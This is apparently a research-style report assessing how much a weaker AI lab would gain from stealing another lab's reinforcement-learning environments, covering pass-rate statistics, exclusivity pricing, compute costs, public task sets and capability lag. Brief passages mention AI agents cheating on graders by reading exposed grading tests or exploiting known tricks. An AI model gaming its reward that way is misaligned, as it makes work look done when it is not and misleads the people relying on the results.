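Published results bear on this only indirectly. The closest is a test by Bae and colleagues that used batches saved during a training run. The later batches were harder for both the starting model and the finished one, so the broad order of difficulty was the same for both despite their difference in strength. But they were two versions of one model, and the test compared batch averages, which don't show whether individual tasks would fall in the same order for both.

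The same experiments give a rough idea of how useful out-of-date records are. Filtering by pass rates measured before training gave at best a little over half the benefit of filtering by pass rates measured during training. A rival using another lab's measurements would probably benefit even less, because its model differs from that lab's in more than the amount of training.

Practice at other labs also supports this. The NorthCUA developers screen tasks again for each model, which they probably wouldn't do if they trusted one model's pass rates for another.

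A ranking can still be useful when it is quite inaccurate. Suppose the rival picks tasks that the owner's old model solved half the time, and its own model's pass rates on a third of them are below 12% or above 88%. If the spread follows a bell curve on the scale of skill and difficulty used above, the average reward variance is still about 0.15, which is 60% of the maximum. The rival's own rollouts would then correct the ranking as training went on. The records therefore save the rival only a round of screening and some wasted early training, because after that it has better measurements of its own.

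### Purchases by Moonshot and Z.ai

The closest real cases involve labs that bought environments. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, a large American data supplier, sells to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They believe that access to such environments did a lot to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. American suppliers of this kind get most of their revenue from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so if they are right, labs behind the frontier have gained a lot from the same sort of product that the leaders buy.

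This is an analyst firm's opinion, published in January 2026 without supporting measurements, and it concerns purchases, not thefts. A customer can ask for tasks that suit its model and complain when a grader breaks, while a thief gets tasks chosen for somebody else's model and no support. A purchase is therefore likely to help a weaker lab more per task than a theft would, though the lab might be able to steal far more tasks than it could afford to buy.

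There is good evidence that American companies make sales of some kind to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises reporting by ChinaTalk and Forbes that American suppliers provide Chinese labs with training services, including some reinforcement learning environments. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Forbes, but that total covers much more than environments and isn't broken down to show them separately. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, lists Surge among four American companies that reportedly work for Chinese labs. None of the four answered the New York Post's request for comment. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that data built by American firms is powering Chinese models and that the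 US government should use existing law to stop the sales.

It is much harder to show what the purchases achieved. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's own paper on the model before K2 Thinking, instead emphasises a large system for synthesising examples of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) takes the technical reports on Kimi K2 and four other models, all from Chinese labs, as evidence that synthetic data forms the core of this kind of training. It also says that the developers have neither released the data nor described in detail how they made it. A supplier's environments could have been part of the mix, but outsiders cannot tell how large a part.

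Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, visited both Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026. According to bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026), a summary of the resulting essay, the Chinese labs, unlike Western ones, preferred to build their reinforcement learning data instead of buying it. A lab with that preference could still have bought some tasks from Surge, but it is hard to believe that bought environments played a huge part. The preference also casts doubt on the claim about GLM-4.6, which rests on Kourabi and Patel's word.

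Moonshot's newer model shows how much a lab in this position can do with environments. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report from July, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot trained nine models, one for each combination of the three domains with three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained one final model to match all nine. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot started 51,219,741 sandboxes (isolated virtual machines where an agent can work) from 1,505,678 disk images.

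That averages 34 sandboxes per image. Some of these sandboxes were copies that Moonshot made to grade finished work without disturbing the original, so the average doesn't count tasks or attempts. Still, a lab that starts tens of millions of sandboxes could put a large stolen suite to use. Moonshot also varied the model's tools, system prompts and memory between groups of tasks. Software this flexible should make it easier to run tasks that somebody else built for a different agent.

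Some of K3's graders look carefully made. In one set of tasks, the model writes fast code for graphics chips, and the grader compares it with expert implementations on correctness and speed. The grader penalises known tricks, such as storing earlier inputs to avoid repeating work. In web development tasks, a project that fails to build gets no reward. Whether Moonshot wrote these graders or bought them, the details show that a lab behind the leaders already has good environments of its own. A stolen suite would add less for such a lab than for one starting with nothing.

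*Kimi K3* reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest proprietary models of the time, but beat the other models in its tests. It is unclear how much of its strength came from environments, because Moonshot also redesigned the architecture and the training data, and says those changes together made scaling 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which covers the model between K2 and K3, describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images and a system that splits a problem among many agents. With so many changes, comparing one Kimi generation with the next can't isolate the effect of buying environments.

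The labs may know the answer. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data industry, reports that model developers there have begun calculating the return on the data they buy. They run *ablations*, training a model with and without a dataset and comparing the results, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. An ablation on a frontier lab's old tasks, run on a weaker model, would be close to the ideal experiment for judging what a stolen suite is worth. Huxiu also mentions buyers who want test questions so they can climb the leaderboards, so a jump in benchmark scores after a purchase could overstate what a model has learned.

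Huxiu reports that Mercor, the task supplier, lost 4 terabytes of data in a leak and that Meta suspended its work with the company. The leak would be evidence about the value of stolen tasks only if the data included usable environments and a rival trained on them.

### What the price of exclusivity measures

A supplier can sell the same tasks to several labs or promise them to one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. The difference may be the market's estimate of what keeping tasks from rivals is worth.

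Much of the premium for exclusivity makes up for lost sales. A supplier that could sell the same tasks to $n$ labs at a price $P$ each will want at least $nP$ to sell them to only one. A supplier that hopes for four or five customers would probably charge four or five times as much for exclusivity, even if the buyer's rivals would gain very little from the tasks. Most environment companies have three customers at most, according to Kourabi and Patel, but many of them work under exclusive contracts, so the low number may reflect exclusivity rather than how many labs would have bought.

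The buyer's decision is more informative. Suppose a lab can have the tasks for $P$ or have them exclusively for $E$. It can train on them equally well either way, so it should pay for exclusivity only if keeping them from others is worth at least

$$E - P.$$

For a task with an ordinary price of $1,000, that comes to $3,000 or $4,000. A lab that pays this much must think exclusivity is worth several times the task's ordinary price. We don't know how often labs accept, so we can't say how common this view is. Huxiu reports exclusive buyouts in China too, so the practice isn't confined to the leading labs.

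Even the premium that some labs pay reflects more than the tasks' training value to others, because a list of tasks also reveals what a lab is trying to teach its models. Barber and Denain write that labs build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Kourabi and Patel report that several labs mostly stopped using the supplier Scale AI after its deal with Meta, because they didn't want Meta to see the data they most wanted.

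These buyers are also probably thinking of rivals at their own level. A new task that one leading lab solves 30% of the time is likely to be good training material for another leading lab. A lab that solves it 3% of the time gets a seventh of the owner's reward variance, as with the hard task in the table. Buyers might therefore pay a high premium even if a stolen suite is worth little to a much weaker lab, at least while the tasks are new.

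A theft ends the secrecy that the owner paid extra for, whoever the thief is. An owner that spent $5,000 on an exclusive task instead of $1,000 on a shared one loses that benefit even if the rival never trains on the task. The rival can still read the instructions and the grader, then commission a similar task at a difficulty that suits its own model.

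## The case that a weaker rival gains little

A stolen suite helps a rival most when the rival's model sometimes solves the tasks that the owner's model has mastered. But a leading lab picks many of its tasks to challenge its newest model, and a much weaker model may almost never solve those. Even with suitable tasks, the rival needs a lot of computing power and a training system that works at scale. And if it can download or buy similar tasks, stealing them only saves money. How much these objections matter depends largely on what else the thief took, especially whether the theft included successful trajectories.

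### Waiting for a first success

A policy with pass rate $p$ needs $1/p$ rollouts on average to solve a task once. It may be unlucky, so a lab that wants a 95% chance of at least one success must plan for

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

rollouts.

| Rival's pass rate | Average rollouts per success | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
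| 1% | 100 | 299 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.16% |

Some of a leading lab's newest tasks could easily be this hard for a rival. Barber and Denain's interviewees accepted tasks that the current model solves only 2–3% of the time. Suppose the rival is as far behind as it was on the hard task in the previous section, which the owner solved in 30% of attempts and the rival in 3%. On the same scale of skill and difficulty, if the owner solves a task 2% of the time, the rival would solve it about 0.15% of the time. The rival would need about 680 rollouts per success, compared with 50 for the owner.

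Making more attempts at a problem helps only up to a point. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to test how best to divide a fixed number of attempts, or rollouts. On hard problems, which a 7-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in 16 attempts, large groups of rollouts on the same problem were essential for finding rare successes. The best group size grew with the total number of rollouts and then levelled off, sooner on hard problems than on easy ones. Groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. A lab with little computing power does best with small groups, which seldom contain a success on a very hard task.

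### Showing the policy part of a solution

A lab can shorten the wait by giving the policy a head start. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, show it the opening part of a worked solution and let it finish. They adjust the length of the hint to the policy's ability:

1. They split the 32 rollouts on each problem into four rounds of eight.
2. In the first round, the policy sees all but the last step of the solution, in case it is very weak.
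3. After each round, they fit a curve to the pass rates so far and use it to choose a hint that should bring the pass rate to one half.
4. They compare all 32 rollouts and update the policy on the text it wrote itself. A small extra term trains it to imitate the hint.
5. They save the last hint length as the starting point for the next time the problem comes up.

The curve comes from the theory of exam questions. If $h$ is the share of the solution that the policy sees, its pass rate is

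$$b + \frac{1-b}{1+e^{-k(h+\mu)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the chance of guessing the answer, $k$ sets how sharply extra help raises the pass rate, and $\mu$ grows with the policy's skill. As the policy improves, it needs a shorter hint to succeed half the time.

The experiment resembles a rival's position because Li and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 22,000 mathematics problems that the larger Qwen2.5-7B had not solved. The small model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 18.5% to 34.2%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 24.2%. They also trained a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 59.0%, compared with 55.7% under ordinary GRPO.

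Most of the small model's gain came from having a substantial hint. Li and colleagues tried four fixed hint lengths. The shortest did no better than GRPO, but the other three gave 31.5% to 31.7%, so matching the hint to the policy added about 2.5 points more.

The four rounds added almost no computing. The main requirement was worked solutions, which a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, had to write. A stolen suite may include reference solutions, but a finished software patch doesn't show the steps that led to it, so a rival might have to reconstruct them.

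### Learning from a hinted model's answers

The hint can also go to a parallel model, and the policy then learns from that model's answers without seeing the hint. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, October 2026) studies this kind of *enrichment*, which means sampling in a way that produces more successes than the policy would find alone.

Enrichment changes which successes the policy learns from. In their example, the policy finds one correct answer 1% of the time and another 4%, while the hinted model finds them 10% and 2% of the time. Training on the hinted model's answers has the same effect as multiplying the reward for the first by ten and halving it for the second, although both are correct.

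A lab can undo this by weighting each answer by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the hinted model. But the weight is the product of the ratios at every token. If the ratio is 1.02 for each of 2,000 tokens, the weight exceeds $10^{17}$, and one answer far outweighs all the others. Kim and Barke compare the weights while the model is still writing the answers. When the weights become too unequal, the program copies the partial answers with large weights, drops some with small weights and resets the weights to their average.

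Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems that it solved about 2% of the time, using groups of 16 and three random seeds. Ordinary training was ahead for roughly the first 250 of 500 steps. But it kept reinforcing successes on the same few problems, and by the end the model, given many attempts at each problem, solved fewer of them than it had before training. Both forms of enrichment avoided this.

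The improvement in single-attempt accuracy was small. With corrected weights, the 95% interval for the advantage over ordinary training ran from −0.21 to +1.12 points, so the advantage could have been zero. With many attempts, the advantage was statistically significant. Kim and Barke prove that, in the simplest version of the algorithm, uncorrected enrichment pushes the policy in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the hinted model's successes. A rival that already has successful trajectories could therefore get a similar effect by imitating them.

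### Starting from the middle of a success

Failure prefixes make an easy task harder by starting the policy inside a wrong answer. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) makes hard tasks easier. The method saves the openings of successful rollouts, starts new groups from them and trains the policy only on the continuations.

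They prefer starting points from which the outcome is most uncertain. Measuring this directly would take extra rollouts, so they use a rough estimate. If the policy's pass rate on the whole task is $p_0$, they estimate its chance of success from a point a share $\alpha$ of the way through a successful rollout as

$$(1-\alpha)p_0 + \alpha.$$

The estimate reaches one half at $\alpha = 0.49$ when the pass rate is 2%, and at $\alpha = 0.29$ when the pass rate is 30%. As the policy improves, the preferred starting point moves closer to the beginning of the task, so the policy has to do more of it itself.

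For mathematics, the researchers began with successful solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and gradually replaced them with solutions from the model being trained. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 19.1% on six benchmarks after this training, 15.4% after ordinary GRPO and 15.7% without training. Starting from random points in a fixed set of DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave 17.1%, so access to those solutions accounts for nearly half of the improvement over GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved only from 37.2% to 37.6%.

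The method did better on BabyAI, a set of simulated worlds where an agent follows written instructions and where the policy restarted only from its own successes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 47.6% and generated 39 million tokens, compared with 30.4% and 81 million tokens for the same algorithm without restarts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, restarts raised the success rate from 42.9% to 49.1%, but the model generated only 5% fewer tokens. Most of these figures come from single runs.

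So hard tasks can still be useful to a weaker lab, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, however, all the methods relied on solutions that the model being trained couldn't have produced reliably. A rival that stole only tasks and graders could get such solutions by running a stronger public model on the tasks and keeping the answers that the graders accept. For tasks that no public model can solve, it would need the owner's trajectories.

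### The bill for running a stolen task

A rival that steals a task must still pay for the rollouts, the model's attempts at the task during training. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated how much the computing for one task would soon cost. They said rollouts for frontier tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they extended a trend of fivefold growth a year to reach 500,000. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, based on the training of DeepSeek-R1. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the rate customers then paid for Grok 4's output, because a developer gives up that income when it uses its chips for training. That comes to $7.50 per rollout, $480 per task in one run and $2,400 if a lab uses the task five times.

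Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and a high compute bill makes expensive tasks look like good value. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate is much lower. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he puts a long rollout on a hard software task at $0.10 to $1, and 100 to 1,000 of them at $10 to $1,000. In the comments, he says that Mechanize probably overstates what labs will spend on an average environment by a factor of ten or more. He argues that labs train on many smaller tasks and that API prices may be three times the cost of the computing. He concedes that the gap is smaller for the hardest software tasks.

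Prices for the best models have risen since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million output tokens, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares the estimates, with the same group size and number of uses.

| Basis of the estimate | One rollout | 64 rollouts | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 100,000 tokens at $15 per million | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
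| Erdil and colleagues, 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 tokens at the newer price of $40 per million | $20 | $1,280 | $6,400 |
| The same, if the price is three times the cost of computing | $6.67 | $427 | $2,133 |
| Greenblatt's range for a hard software task | $0.10–$1 | $6.40–$64 | $32–$320 |

The newer price is probably higher than a rival would pay, because it is for the strongest models on sale and the rival would be training a weaker one. The training run on 1,800 tasks that Mercor's chief executive described cost roughly $280 of computing per task, which is between the extremes.

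Running one group of 64 rollouts on each of 50,000 stolen tasks would cost $24 million at Mechanize's projected rate of $7.50 per rollout, and between $320,000 and $3.2 million at Greenblatt's. Very hard tasks cost far more to learn from. At Mechanize's rate, one success on a task with a 0.1% pass rate would cost $7,500 on average.

High compute costs also limit how much a theft can save. If a task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 to run over its life, getting it for free cuts the total by 29%. If computing costs $6,400, the saving is 14%. Greenblatt's estimate is lower, but he also expects labs to spend about ten times as much on computing for reinforcement learning as on environments. At that ratio, free tasks would save a lab only 9%. Labs' total budgets also appear to be much larger for computing than for environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's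 research and development computing in 2026, while Anthropic had discussed spending a little over $1 billion on environments.

This estimate of the savings assumes that the rival could have bought equally good tasks. If it has plenty of chips but no suitable tasks to run on them, the stolen tasks could be worth much more to it than their price. The rival's compute bill may also shrink while it waits. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast.

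A rival must also be able to run the training. A founder told Barber and Denain that large-scale reinforcement learning systems are quite hard to build, but smaller ones are now readily available. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 announcement from Prime Intellect, which provides computing and sandboxes for training, includes settings for training the open model GLM-4.5-Air on software tasks in two days. The run used six H200 nodes. If each had the usual eight chips, that is about 2,300 chip-hours, which many university groups could afford. This run doesn't prove that a lab could run 50,000 varied tasks from somebody else's suite, but Moonshot's tens of millions of sandboxes suggest that at least one lab behind the leaders could.

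### How little a long rollout reveals

Toby Ord makes a more general case against relying on long tasks. He argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a pass-or-fail result gives a model at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. With pass rate $p$, the average amount is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.19 bits at 3% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. Ord estimates that agents working on tasks at the edge of their ability may write a million tokens before they get a result. In pretraining, a model can learn up to about 3 bits from every token, even late in training. He estimates that pretraining provides about a million times as much information per unit of computing.

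The owner has the same problem, so low information alone doesn't favour either lab. The formula, like reward variance, treats pass rates of 20% and 80% alike, so both measures favour the lab whose pass rate is closer to 50%. On a task that the owner solves 95% of the time and the rival 40%, a rollout gives the owner 0.29 bits and the rival 0.97. The rival gains less than the owner from tasks that are hard for both.

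Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may learn less than the maximum, and a grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. Some bits are also worth more than others, since it almost always matters whether an attempt succeeded but hardly ever matters exactly how a careless internet comment was worded.

He suspects that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills deeply but doesn't carry over well to other work. If so, a rival would improve at what the stolen suite covers and little else. Zeng and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since training on a wider variety of environments made their models better in unfamiliar ones.

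### Labs that would sooner imitate

According to the founder who told Barber and Denain how hard large-scale reinforcement learning is, weaker labs tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, which avoids much of that difficulty. Another interviewee pointed out that fine-tuning needs only one good trajectory and no reliable grader. On this view, a weaker rival would leave a stolen suite largely unused, because the suite's graders and carefully chosen difficulty matter most for reinforcement learning, which the rival does little of.

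This is one founder's impression of the market. Another founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing model solutions. The preference also matters less if the thief took stored trajectories. These are ready for fine-tuning, and leading labs already reuse them in mid-training. Without them, the rival would have to produce successful trajectories itself, though it could use the stolen graders to help identify them.

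However, imitation can make a model much worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, its average fell from 15.7% to 6.9%. Using the same solutions as starting points raised it to 19.1%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did slightly better than GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (25.8% against 24.2%) but worse for the 7-billion-parameter one (50.4% against 55.7%). Stolen trajectories would probably help a lab that can do both imitation and reinforcement learning more than one that can only imitate.

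### Free tasks and shared ones

A weaker rival may not need to steal environments, because many tasks are already public. Prime Intellect has announced that it is offering about 365,000 tasks from 23 public sets: 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in command-line use and 137,600 in web search. Other groups built the sets, each with its own format and grading scripts. Prime Intellect made them work through a common interface and prepared about 135,000 disk images for the sandboxes in which tasks run.

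The total of 365,000 tasks overstates how many are sound. The company ran fail-to-pass checks on several software sets, repeating some up to ten times to catch unreliable tests. R2E-Gym kept 4,522 of its 4,578 tasks, but Multi-SWE kept only 2,232 of 4,703, and SWE-rebench-V2 kept 6,275 of 32,079. Across the five training sets with published figures, about 52% of tasks passed. The total still includes many of the rejected tasks, and some sets have not yet been checked. It also includes public benchmarks, which would no longer be valid tests for a lab that trained on them.

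A task can pass every check and still have a poor grader. Many of the tests are based on the original programmer's fix and require details like the exact wording of an error message, so they reject other correct solutions. Some public sets also left their grading tests where an agent could read them. Prime Intellect now hides these tests until it scores the attempt, but it still grades in the sandbox where the agent worked and warns that cheating is still possible. A leading lab's suite may have better graders after many rounds of repair, which is one reason a rival might want it despite the free alternatives.

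Many of the free tasks seem to be about the right difficulty for a model some way behind the leaders. In the run with GLM-4.5-Air, the average training reward stayed between about 0.17 and 0.50, so the tasks were neither hopeless nor close to saturated, but this was only one model on one of the 23 sets. Most of the software tasks in the free collection require a single fix to existing code, while in the newest private ones, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, an agent works with the issue trackers and editors that programmers use every day. Only 50 tasks in the collection come from a set devoted to investigation and design in real software projects.

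The match in subject matter is worse. The collection has no tasks for filing expense reports, updating customer records or building spreadsheets, and Barber and Denain found that such office work was a major area of growth. Code and mathematics are the most plentiful subjects. Good office tasks need a convincing copy of the software, and one researcher complained that many people build buggy clones that are useless for training. A rival would therefore gain little from stealing another 50,000 ordinary bug-fixing tasks, but could gain a lot from a few thousand well-tested office tasks.

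A weaker rival could buy some tasks instead of stealing them. Suppliers sell many tasks without exclusive rights. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at the usual prices. That is a small collection for a leading lab, but a lab with so little to spend on tasks would probably struggle to pay for the computing to run many more. Theft is most useful to a lab that has the chips but can't get the tasks, because a competitor has bought exclusive rights or suppliers won't sell to it. If the US government stopped American suppliers from selling to Chinese labs, as Dagher urges, more labs would be in that position.

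## How the gap between labs and the pace of progress decide the matter

Both cases about theft can be right about the same suite at different times. On the day of the theft, the newest tasks may be far too hard for the rival. A year later, the owner may have mastered them while the rival solves them about half the time. How soon that happens, if it happens at all, depends on how far behind the rival is and how fast each lab improves.

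### The same curve, some months later

A simple model with invented inputs shows the timing. As before, the pass rate is a logistic function of a policy's skill minus the task's difficulty. Both labs gain $v$ units of skill a year, and the rival always trails by $g$ units, so it reaches any level of skill $g/v$ years after the owner. This delay is the *capability lag*. On every task,

$$p_{\text{rival}}(t) = p_{\text{owner}}\left(t - \frac{g}{v}\right).$$

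Reward variance and the chance of a mixed group depend only on the pass rate, so the rival's curve for either measure is the owner's curve delayed by the capability lag. The same is true of Zyphra's weighting, even though the sum rule doesn't hold for it.

Suppose the owner solves a task 30% of the time when the theft happens. The table shows that task as the owner improves, for one rival two units behind and another five units behind.

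| Owner's pass rate | Owner's reward variance | Pass rate, rival 2 units behind | Reward variance, 2 behind | Pass rate, rival 5 units behind | Reward variance, 5 behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (theft) | 0.210 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.070 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.08 | 0.070 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
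| 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

With a gap of two units, the owner at first gets four times as much signal as the rival. They get equal signal when the owner reaches 0.73 and the rival 0.27. By the time the owner reaches 0.95, the rival is at 0.73 and gets over four times as much signal as the owner. Whatever the gap, the two get equal signal half a lag after the owner's signal peaks, and the rival's signal peaks half a lag after that.

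With a gap of five units, all this happens later and is more lopsided. The rival starts at a pass rate of 0.3%, so only about one in 22 of its groups of 16 contains a success. The two labs' signals are equal when the owner's pass rate reaches 92%, and by then both are weak. The rival's signal peaks when its own pass rate reaches one half. At that point the owner solves the task 99.3% of the time and gets about a thirty-eighth as much signal, so a suite can be most useful to the thief when it is nearly useless to its owner.

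Total signal takes longer to turn in the rival's favour. Reward variance is also the slope of the logistic curve, so summing it as skill grows gives the rise in the pass rate. Between the theft and the crossover, an owner two units ahead collects about twice as much signal as the rival (a rise of 0.43 against 0.21). By the time the owner's pass rate reaches 0.95, the totals are about level, at 0.65 for the owner and 0.68 for the rival. A rival five units behind has collected only 0.12 by then. Given enough time, either rival gets more out of the task than the owner does after the theft, because its pass rate has further to rise. But an owner that mainly cares about keeping its lead over the next few months has less to fear from the more distant rival.

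### Where the model breaks

If the labs improve at different speeds, the lag between them changes over time. Suppose the rival starts two units behind and improves half as fast as the owner. The task is then most useful to the rival only after the owner's pass rate has passed 99%, compared with 88% if both labs improved at the same speed. A rival that improves faster than the owner catches up and reaches that point sooner.

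Labs might progress at different speeds partly because of their access to chips. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) includes a summary of a November report that said US limits on advanced computing could stretch Moonshot's release gap from six months to 12 or longer. A successful theft would also make the speeds unequal. The model leaves this effect out because it assumes that skill rises on a set schedule, whatever the labs train on. It measures a lab's opportunity to learn from a task, which the lab may waste.

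Adaptive tasks, like those of Zeng and colleagues, remove the delay. If a generator keeps each policy near the pass rate at which it learns most, its tasks stay useful to the owner and are useful to the rival from the start. Both labs can use the generator at the same time, provided the rival's model can learn from the easiest level and the owner's can still learn from the harder ones.

The most serious problem is that the value of a stolen task depends on how the rival gains the skill to use it. In the table, the rival two units behind must gain nearly three units before the task is most useful. If those gains come from easier tasks in the same stolen suite, the theft gives the rival a series of tasks that it can use as it improves. If they come from the rival's own training, it probably has other tasks of the right difficulty by then, and the stolen one adds little. The stolen task would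 still give mixed groups, so the rival couldn't tell from its training logs that the theft had become almost worthless.

Z.ai's recent models show how fast a lab behind the frontier can improve through *post-training*, the stages after pretraining that include reinforcement learning. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 about two months later, in August. Z.ai, quoted by SemiAnalysis, said the new model uses the same pretrained base and "every gain comes from post-training".

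Greenblatt argues that the steady trend in AI progress already includes the effect of labs getting better environments, since progress would have slowed without them. If that also holds for labs behind the frontier, a rival that keeps pace with the owner must already be finding good tasks of its own. A stolen set would then be worth only what it adds to those tasks.

### How fast pass rates rise

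Benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for a lab's private tasks, but their scores are dated. One of the hardest is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

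If every project had the average pass rate, a group of 16 attempts would have had a one-in-three chance of being mixed in 2025 and would almost certainly be mixed now. The reward variance would have risen tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.242. A lab that threw out tasks like these in 2025 as hopeless would have thrown out some good training material for 2026. (The index itself would make an awkward environment, because its graders are people.)

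Progress was very uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and the next version more than doubled that. On the logistic scale, this one step accounts for about a third of the gain since October 2025.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, the best model scored about 65% in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 80.9%, according to *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) lists a top score of 95.0% on 16 June 2026, for Claude Fable 5. CodingFleet gives the same model 93.9%. Both figures are just above Kim and colleagues' cutoff for a saturated task, so June 2026 is a reasonable estimate of when the benchmark as a whole became saturated. Princeton researchers had published the original SWE-bench about two years earlier, at a 2024 conference.

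CodingFleet also reports 88.0% for Fable 5 on an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Scores have since fallen again on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the best Claude models get about 65%. Benchmark builders retire easy material much as labs do. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index of model ability in October, it removed saturated questions from one component test.

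The next table converts the rises to the model's scale, treating each score as if it were the pass rate of a single task. It includes a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of findings on the subject.

| Test | Rise in best score | Months | Units gained | Units per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
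| IKEA furniture assembly | 28% to 80% | 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% to 95% | 16 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

A pace of around three units a year is probably too slow for a single task, because it reflects an average over many tasks. When models improve, their scores rise a lot on tasks near their level but hardly move on tasks they always or never solve, which slows the rise in the average.

The strategy game Slay the Spire is close to such a test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. If "struggling" means winning one run in ten, they improved at a rate of about nine units a year.

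Most groups of 16 are mixed when the pass rate is between about 4% and 96%, a range of 6.4 units. A policy improving by three units a year would cross that range in about two years, and one improving by nine units a year would cross it in under nine months. Both estimates assume that the lab's models improve in general without training on the task, which would use it up sooner.

### How far behind the rivals are

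Researchers measure the lag by finding how long ago the best closed model was as good as a given open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Most open-weight models near the frontier come from labs that trail the leaders, so their lag is a fair estimate of a rival's. In the newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. According to EconoTimes, Ergo's figure is the time it took to match Claude Fable 5.

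Other measurements of the lag mostly fall between four and seven months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index of ability in the first part of 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On the IKEA test, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

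The lag depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores leading models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with older Claude models and found it four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but seven months behind on long ones. If the same holds for other skills, a rival will wait longest to benefit from the long tasks that labs now pay most for.

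The lag also changes over time, so the model's assumption of a constant lag is only approximate. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew by about a month between its two estimates, while AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

Public tests probably understate the lag. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may come from the change in subject matter, since the company replaced several tests at once.

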